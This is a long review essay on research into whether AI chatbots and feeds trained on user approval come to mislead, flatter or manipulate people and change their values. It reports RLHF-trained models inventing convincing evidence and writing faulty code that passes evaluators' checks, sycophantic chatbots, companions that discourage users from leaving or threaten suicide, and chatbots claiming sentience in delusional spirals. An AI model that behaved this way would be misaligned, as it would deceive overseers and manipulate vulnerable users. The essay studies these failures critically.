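The simulated users were language models following instructions, and a trick that works on them might not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model usually learns to predict people's judgements and scores the first model's output. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They paid 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes for each.

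People approved of the models' work more often after training, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. They also accepted many more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the score | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
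| Questions, scored by a model of judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own checks. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and tested them slightly more, so they hadn't become lazier.

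In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported problems in the code behind these results, which had looked like the missing human evidence. Carroll had also co-led the experiment with simulated users, so he was not a sceptic about the general danger. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The models that supplied the score saw none of the passage, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

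Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering versions with the full passages, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer conflicted with accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the newer model or the other changes must also have made a difference. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

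Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. This is a fair reason to limit what evaluators see, but a weaker reason to withhold the passage from the model, because a developer would normally let the model read it. The experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on evaluators' judgements makes models misleading, but it does suggest that training can do so when the score contains no information about the truth.

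The lonely user's chatbot is in a similar position, since its score doesn't reflect whether her friend had a good reason to cancel. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reading task by restoring the passage, but there is no equivalent text to restore for a friendship.

### Ratings from real users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbots' replies. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to several models without knowing which was which. They preferred the models trained on ratings to the original Llama model. Those models had also become wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

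This change is much milder than praising a theft, but it is the kind that matters in the lonely user's case, and it came from ordinary people's ratings. The participants judged conversations that lasted a few minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how months of such conversations would affect them. Adapting a model to each person's own ratings gave little advantage over pooling everyone's. This result doesn't support the idea that precisely targeting individuals works better, although an average across all participants could hide its effect on a few vulnerable people.

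Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they were much worse at predicting individual judgements. They also resembled each other too closely and talked about different things than the real participants did. If the same is true of the users that Williams and colleagues simulated, that study's results are more reliable about the general direction of training than about which users would approve of what.

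Meta's live experiment with heart emoji suggests that real approval does sometimes reward harm. Han and colleagues found that the model they trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the problem. The chatbots trained partly on hearts still did somewhat worse on safety than the baseline. As in the therapy setting, training for approval conflicted with safety, though here the separate safety score limited the effect.

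### Testing finished models over several turns

Other researchers test models that companies have already released. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 1,000 invented situations. In each, GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses in a four-turn conversation. A second copy of GPT-4o then scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence.

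The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so ability alone does not explain manipulation. Flattery and encouraging dependence were most common when the user wanted emotional support. No model flatly denied an established fact, which Yue and colleagues attribute to safety training. The models were more often vague or tried to make users doubt their own view of the situation.

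Each tested model also received a hidden instruction that set its main objective, so the benchmark mostly measures how a model pursues a purpose someone has given it. This is closer to Anna's chatbot than to David's. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores changed a great deal when the researchers replaced the instruction with a more harmful or more benign one. The scoring also used the models' private reasoning as a sign of hidden strategy, so it is open to the same doubts as Pedro's scratchpad.

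*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. It separates a model's propensity to use manipulative techniques from their efficacy, or how much they change what people believe and do. The distinction is useful because a chatbot may use guilt or false urgency without influencing anyone, or change someone's mind by giving good reasons.

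Neither measurement shows why a model uses a technique. If a chatbot encourages dependence, it may have copied this from people, followed an instruction, or learned it because users approved. Only in the last case would users' reactions help explain the behaviour in the way Pepp and colleagues require for manipulation without intent. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on approval, and ideally repeat the training with users who don't reward the behaviour.

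## What records of deployed chatbots and feeds show

In spring 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, released the result to the public and withdrew it within days. This was close to an accidental before-and-after test of training on user approval.

Most records of deployed systems are less informative about training. Outsiders can collect what a chatbot wrote or a feed displayed, and may find a pattern. It is harder to show that the pattern changed what people value, and harder still to trace the pattern to what the company optimized.

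### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. The new model flattered users and urged them towards impulsive actions, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

OpenAI did intend ChatGPT to be supportive, and said in its first statement about the episode that such qualities can have "unintended side effects". Its published guidelines for the model already discouraged sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Anna, the engineer who wants users to drift away from their friends, would have had no reason to withdraw a chatbot that worked so well on its users. But companies also withdraw products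 to protect their reputations, so the withdrawal is only moderate evidence of what OpenAI intended.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Yet none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was somewhat closer to Carla, who suspects a problem and doesn't look into it, than to David, who has no reason to expect any harm.

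People's approval was part of the score during training, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The user tests behind that decision measured people's ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used the model. So even if the model had learned all its flattery from ordinary text, the flattery may have reached the public partly because of its effect on people, which is what the explanatory condition requires.

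The evidence for this is incomplete, because the test users may have liked something else about the update. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the feedback signal had "likely" amplified the problem. It could have tested this by retraining the model without that signal and measuring the difference, but it did not report doing so. It also did not report measuring users' values, which probably would not have changed much in a few days.

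### Logs of delusional spirals

Much longer records exist for a small group of people who say chatbots harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Some had answered a public survey, and others came through a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. All the logs contained signs of delusional thinking. About half involved far-fetched scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

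The researchers defined 28 codes for types of message, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to all the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers 78% of the time, but agreement was much lower for some codes, including the one for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

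More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot said or implied that it had feelings or was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages.

Romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot also predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues stress that they found only correlations, and this one has several possible explanations. One is that training taught chatbots to flirt because flirting keeps people talking.

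Romance may simply have more chances to come up in long conversations. Suppose that conversations of 20 messages never turn romantic, that conversations of 200 messages often do, and that the romance has no effect on their length. A romantic message halfway through a long conversation would be followed by 100 more messages, compared with 10 for a message halfway through a short one. The researchers controlled for each message's relative position in its conversation, but that would not remove this difference. A person who has fallen in love with a chatbot is also likely to keep talking to it whatever it says back.

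Even if flirting prolonged conversations, training would have selected it for that reason only if the score rewarded long conversations or something correlated with them. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often deny optimizing for time spent. A score based on approval can even shorten conversations, as when Meta's chatbot learned to end them. The chatbots might instead have learned from novels and other text that a declaration of love tends to get a romantic reply.

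The model was usually GPT-4o when the researchers could identify it. But the April 2025 update can't explain most of what they found, because it was available for less than a week and some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months.

In one log, a user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. A user who selects whatever wording brings back the character she loves is optimizing the chatbot slightly, without changing its training. The character's behaviour then persists partly because of its effect on her, so it could meet the explanatory condition even though no company selected it.

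The logs do show people changing over time. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. That change was mainly one of belief, but other participants damaged their relationships and careers, and one took their own life. Because everyone in the sample had come to harm, the logs can't show how often similar conversations leave people largely unchanged.

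### Companion apps

A company that sells companionship has a more obvious reason to keep its users attached. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used dedicated companion apps and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship.

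Participants described companions that followed up nearly everything they said with another question. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another participant told hers that she would like to go out and talk to people instead. It said this might be good for her, but "until then, you always have me".

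Some participants had trouble leaving. A woman who had decided to delete her app had second thoughts after the companion's farewell. Another companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. But a user of the app had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so it may have been playing the role. The threat is therefore weak evidence that the company had trained its model to make such threats.

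Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are designed to retain users. They infer this from the companions' behaviour and the companies' need for profit, without any data from the companies. In their most suggestive example, an app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. When one participant argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she used up her messages winning him back and had to pay for more. The company clearly chose the limit. Whether it also favoured the arguments is unknown, but an A/B test on revenue could have selected a quarrelsome boyfriend even if no one intended to create one.

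A reward for approval may not be the cause of the constant questions, because training on heart emoji made Meta's chatbot ask fewer of them. The cause might instead be a reward for the number of messages sent, or a written instruction from the company.

Goodbyes are a good place to look for the influence of engagement, because the company stands to lose engagement when a user leaves. Moore and colleagues cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, which found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when people try to end a conversation. An emotional appeal made just as someone is leaving is more suspicious than general warmth. But people also sound disappointed when their friends leave, and a model could have learned this from them. An increase in these appeals after a company started to reward longer sessions would be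 stronger evidence that engagement influenced them.

Reddit posts cover many more users, though in less detail. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions. They sorted the accounts by the companion's role, such as soulmate or coach, and looked for signs of addiction. Users with romantic companions often described using them to manage their mood. Disruption to offline relationships and personal goals was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), so a chatbot may not need a romantic role to disrupt a user's relationships.

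These patterns come from what people chose to post. Agarwal and colleagues limited their sample from the largest community, which had 1.5 million members, to posts with a high popularity score, and this probably favoured dramatic stories. People whose lives are already in disorder may also be more likely to want a coach.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied more than 30,000 chatbot conversations that people had posted as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots closely mirrored their users' emotions. That might encourage attachment, but the average screenshot showed only five or six turns, too few to reveal any change in the user. The chatbots may also have learned the mirroring from ordinary text rather than from any reward.

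### A week of conversations with Claude

Companies can study ordinary users as well as those who come forward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations. The researchers were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace her own value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

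| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 conversations |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or told users to leave them, much as the lonely user's chatbot told her she deserved better than her friend.

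The rates are hard to interpret because they count conversations, not people. Someone who talks to a chatbot four times a day has nearly 1,500 conversations a year, and would experience severe distortion of beliefs about once a year if it were spread evenly among users. But it might happen repeatedly to a few people and never to most. Sharma and colleagues found that it was more likely when users were vulnerable or attached to the chatbot, which suggests that some people face much more of it than others.

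In this sample, the researchers found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted, but no signs that anyone's value judgements had become distorted. The lack of such signs is very weak evidence that no one's values were distorted, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and relied on signs such as expressions of regret. The lonely user sincerely prefers the chatbot's company, so she would express no regret, and no single conversation would show that she used to prefer her friends.

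Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. Training a chatbot on these ratings would therefore penalize some of the harm that users noticed, but reward the chatbot for misleading users who never found out.

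These ratings suggest what training on approval would reward, but Anthropic's training might reward something else. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, which scores replies during training and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to select the best reply from larger and larger groups. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, they would have become more common among those selected as the groups grew, but their share changed little.

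This preference model did not favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them either. This is evidence against the simple explanation that Claude behaves this way because the preference model rewards it. But the prompts were artificial, the model that classified the replies was inconsistent, and a preference model is only one part of how a company trains a chatbot.

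Anthropic says that the users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and Claude provides them. The researchers did find that users very often asked for these. Their requests may reduce the company's share of the blame, but they don't settle whether Claude manipulated anyone. The lonely user might ask her chatbot whether her friend was wrong to cancel, and a flattering answer could still exploit her mood. Anthropic also has an interest in describing its users as willing participants.

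### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Feeds are easier to audit, because researchers can compare what the ranking system shows with what people would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

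The ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. The tweets it selected were angrier than the recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations. Readers felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the selected tweets. Overall, they liked the selected tweets slightly better than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the selected political tweets less (by 0.18).

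Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, it seems to have increased use of the site while showing people more of what they said they didn't want. The connection with what the company optimized is unusually clear, because the ranking worked by predicting engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. Milli and colleagues used recent tweets from the same accounts for comparison, so they could rule out the possibility that people had simply chosen to follow angry accounts. The ranking may still have influenced whom people followed in the first place, or what authors had learned to write.

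The audit provides much weaker evidence about values. If a tweet makes a person feel worse about her political opponents, that feeling may fade within hours. Milli and colleagues also cite a longer randomized experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political hostility.

The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the tweets she said she wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but most of the hostility that disappeared was aimed at her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real feed of this kind might look different. Still, a company that ranked tweets by stated preferences instead of engagement might reinforce its users' existing opinions more.

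### What internal data would add

The Twitter audit links a pattern to what a company optimized, and the delusional spiral logs show how individuals changed over time, but no study here does both. A company could learn more from records it probably already has. For the lonely user's chatbot, researchers would need to know which reward signals were used to train each version and how heavily each was weighted. They could then retrain a copy without the thumbs-up signal and see whether it still took her side against her friend.

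They would also need the results of the company's A/B tests, including those for versions it rejected, to see whether the flattery stayed because it brought people back. Messages between staff could show whether anyone understood this at the time. Lawsuits may make some of this material public, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

Chat logs rarely contain the evidence needed to show whether a user's values changed. Before the lonely user started using the chatbot, someone would have to ask her how much she valued evenings with her friends, then ask her again months later. Companies may not have the conversations from those months. Anthropic, for example, keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period. Researchers would also need to compare her with similar users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of worrying conversations,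 both those that ended badly and those that ended without reported harm.

Outside researchers have begun to get some access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford. It also analysed about 250,000 coding conversations for METR, which evaluates AI models. These came from before and after a new model's release so that METR could compare usage.

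Such comparisons can be misleading because the users may change along with the model. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, disempowerment potential rose sharply around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new models had caused the rise. People might have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

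An A/B test avoids this problem if it assigns people to versions at random. Suppose a company ran one for six months, with two chatbots whose training differed only in the thumbs-up signal, and asked both groups about their friendships at the start and the end. If the chatbots behaved differently, the signal would be the likely cause, and if the groups' answers diverged, the company would have evidence that the signal had changed what people valued. But the company would be giving thousands of people a chatbot it suspected of isolating them. It would need to decide in advance how much harm would stop the test.

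## Experiments on whether AI changes people's values

Researchers have run shorter and safer experiments than that six-month trial, usually by randomly assigning paid volunteers to different chatbots or feeds. In some, they told the chatbot to change people's minds, which makes it similar to Anna's. In others, the system agreed with people or ranked posts, and the researchers looked for changes that nobody had told it to produce.

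An ordinary chatbot may influence people less than one told to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side moved people towards it, while models that discussed the same issues in their usual way had no detectable effect. The estimate for the usual models was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

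### Moral ratings after five minutes

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of these conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating, while in the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

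The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and it was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

| Acts | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
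| Chatbot talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The evidence for immediate changes is fairly convincing, though the sample is small, and the result for strictness depends on the 26 people who had rated at least one of the discussed acts below 5. The evidence that the changes lasted is weaker. Extreme answers tend to be followed by milder ones, because someone who gives an act an 8 today might have given it a 7 on most other days. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift would look like persuasion.

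To check for drift, Teng and colleagues looked at acts the chatbot had not discussed, separating those people had rated high from those they had rated low. Neither set of ratings changed significantly over five minutes. Over the following two weeks, the high ratings fell, while ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency stayed about the same, so the gap between the two must have narrowed. The researchers compared the first ratings with the second and the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third would have shown more directly how much of the persuasion was left.

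The comparison with a chat about dogs and cats also doesn't show how five minutes of even-handed discussion about the manager would have affected people's ratings. People who think about the manager for that long may become less sure of an extreme rating without anyone steering them.

Even a lasting change in these ratings might not be a change in values. Someone who lowers her rating of the manager from 8 to 7 may care about fairness as much as before but have thought of pressures on him that she had overlooked. If the chatbot had made people care less about fairness, they would probably also have wanted lighter punishments, but it didn't reliably change how much punishment they thought was deserved. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgement and that they instructed the chatbot to change only the ratings of immorality.

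It isn't obvious that the chatbot manipulated anyone, either. Its instructions were to raise relevant considerations, such as foreseeable harm or the pressure a person was under, and to make the final rating "more justified and more reflective". Barnhill might not object to that if the considerations were good. Klenk would probably call it manipulation, because the chatbot would have argued the opposite if the participant had started at the other end of the scale.

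*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) more clearly shows the difference between changing people's values and appealing to them. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one emphasized needs at home, such as education and healthcare, another argued for higher defence spending, and the third was neutral. People's preferences moved in the direction their chatbot favoured, but over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending kept their original position or hardened it. The chatbots worked best on people who already held the values they appealed to, so the experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can use someone's values than that it can replace them.

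### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much larger and longer experiment found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

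Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because in ordinary life people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument about politics.

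The open conversation's advantage would probably shrink with time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument produced.

This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots can easily change people's politics in secret. It is weaker evidence about the lonely user, whose chatbot became part of her daily life by agreeing with her. The covert chatbot argued against what people already thought, and could do so only when the subject came up. Someone who mainly wants recipes and help with emails may seldom mention economic policy, but the lonely user's chatbot could flatter her in every conversation.

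In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice over five to ten exchanges. Some of the chatbots had hidden aims, such as selling a product or encouraging dependence in people who said they were lonely. They found that methods for detecting manipulative tactics in the conversations did not predict how much people's beliefs had changed, which is a reason to measure a model's use of such tactics separately from how well they work.

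The measure for lonely participants was how strongly they agreed that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. A person could come to believe this after one helpful conversation and still prefer to get support from friends.

### Flattery in one conversation

Researchers usually study sycophancy by telling a chatbot to agree with people. They don't tell it to damage anyone's relationships, so any damage to them is a by-product of the agreement, as it would be in Ben's case.

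In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger, about 2 points and 1.3 points, when people only imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

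Cheng and colleagues told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, rather than flattery making others surer. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance affects how people see their conflicts, but it probably overstates the effect of flattery relative to ordinary, balanced advice.

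*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) later used a more neutral comparison, between a sycophantic chatbot and one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one did not blame the other person in the conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results can be right, but the later one suggests that a single flattering conversation has a smaller effect than the earlier experiment implied.

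Flattery did change what people expected from their friends. In another of the experiments, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with a chatbot, and then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand them, and they were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. That feeling alone might well lead the lonely user to call her friend less often, even if she thought no worse of her friend.

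### Flattery for three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most relevant experiment on slow change. They randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, because flattery could do the most harm there.

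By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than it was among people with the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so this result is less secure than one the researchers had set out to test.

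The differences are small, but they resemble the change that critics worry about. The researchers also found some evidence that satisfaction fell because people were comparing others with a flattering chatbot, not because others had become less understanding. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap statistically accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction.

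Unlike the lonely user, these participants did not spend less time with others. The effects also were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, as they would be if lonely people were especially susceptible. Three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to change how much time people spend with others, or most people may keep seeing their friends just as often even when they find them a little less satisfying.

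There is much less experimental evidence about companions that people talk to for months. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people's emotional dependence on a chatbot varied with whether they used text or voice and with the type of conversation. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or were more attracted to it socially, became more dependent. The trial is useful for comparing designs, but comparing voice with text can't show how people would have changed without a chatbot.

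The same paper describes research that followed users of Replika, a companion app, and found that they came to trust it and confide in it more over time. Those users had chosen to start and to keep using the app. People for whom it didn't work would have been more likely to leave, so the app may look better at building trust than it is.

### Seven weeks of X's feed

The clearest evidence of a lasting change comes from an experiment on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to either a chronological feed or the algorithmic feed that X recommends for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About 5,000 people took part, and the researchers surveyed them before and after, according to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works.

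People who moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one used the site more and became more conservative in their political opinions. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds X's 'For You' Algorithm Skews Exposure Right*, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans favour. But Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party participants identified with. People's political priorities are closer to values than their beliefs about single facts are, though priorities can also change with the news.

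Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had little effect on their views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* attributes this to the conservative activists whom the algorithm had led people to follow. Their posts kept appearing after the switch because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows.

This could explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when researchers switched off the algorithm. If a feed changes people mostly through what they choose to follow, switching it off later would not undo the change, because they would still follow the same accounts. We could then learn little from those experiments about what the feeds had done to people years earlier. Or Meta's algorithms may have had less political effect than X's.

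The experiment can't show whether the political change was an unintended by-product of ranking for engagement. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. The algorithm may have learned that such posts kept people on the site, or someone at the company may have wanted people to see them.

### Do small steps add up?

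Whether small changes add up depends partly on how long each one lasts. Suppose every conversation moves a person's opinion by one unit, and a fraction *r* of any change survives until the next conversation. The total change then can't exceed 1/(1 − *r*) units, however many conversations the person has.

If 40% of a change remains after a month, as in the research on political persuasion, and the change keeps fading at the same rate, monthly conversations could move her at most about 1.7 times as much as a single one. Weekly conversations could move her nearly five times as much as a single one, because about 80% of each change would remain a week later. Both figures depend on the chatbot being as persuasive the tenth time as the first, which is unlikely if it has already used its best arguments.

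The three-week experiment mostly showed an early change that stayed about the same size. The sycophantic chatbot's advantage as a source of advice did not grow from week to week, as it should have if each conversation had pushed people a little further towards it. One measure, how well people felt the chatbot understood them, kept rising. It rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. A commercial chatbot with a memory could have a stronger effect, but that is a guess.

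Some steps have lasting effects even if a person forgets them, because they change what happens to her next. Following an activist on X takes a second and affects every later visit to the site. If the lonely user turns down enough invitations, her friends may stop inviting her, and she will then have more free evenings for the chatbot even if its flattery no longer affects her. The simple calculation leaves out this kind of change, which is probably more worrying. The experiment on X is evidence that it happens with feeds. For chatbots, the lack of any fall in time spent with other people is evidence against it, at least over three weeks.

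### Did people notice, and did they mind?

Teng and colleagues say that their participants were unaware of the persuasion, but they inferred this from participants rating the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. That is poor evidence of unawareness, since people can enjoy an argument with someone who is obviously trying to change their mind. It would have been better to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was doing.

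People can recognize flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants describing their chatbots in their own words called the sycophantic one "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. The lonely user might likewise agree that her chatbot is rather flattering and still think it is right about her friend.

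People find it even harder to notice how much an influence has affected them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent. Without the experts knowing, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour on each of several judgement calls. On the choices about how to analyse the data, the experts went with the agent 86% of the time. More than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their decisions. These choices were technical and didn't concern values, but the participants were specialists who had good reason to watch for errors.

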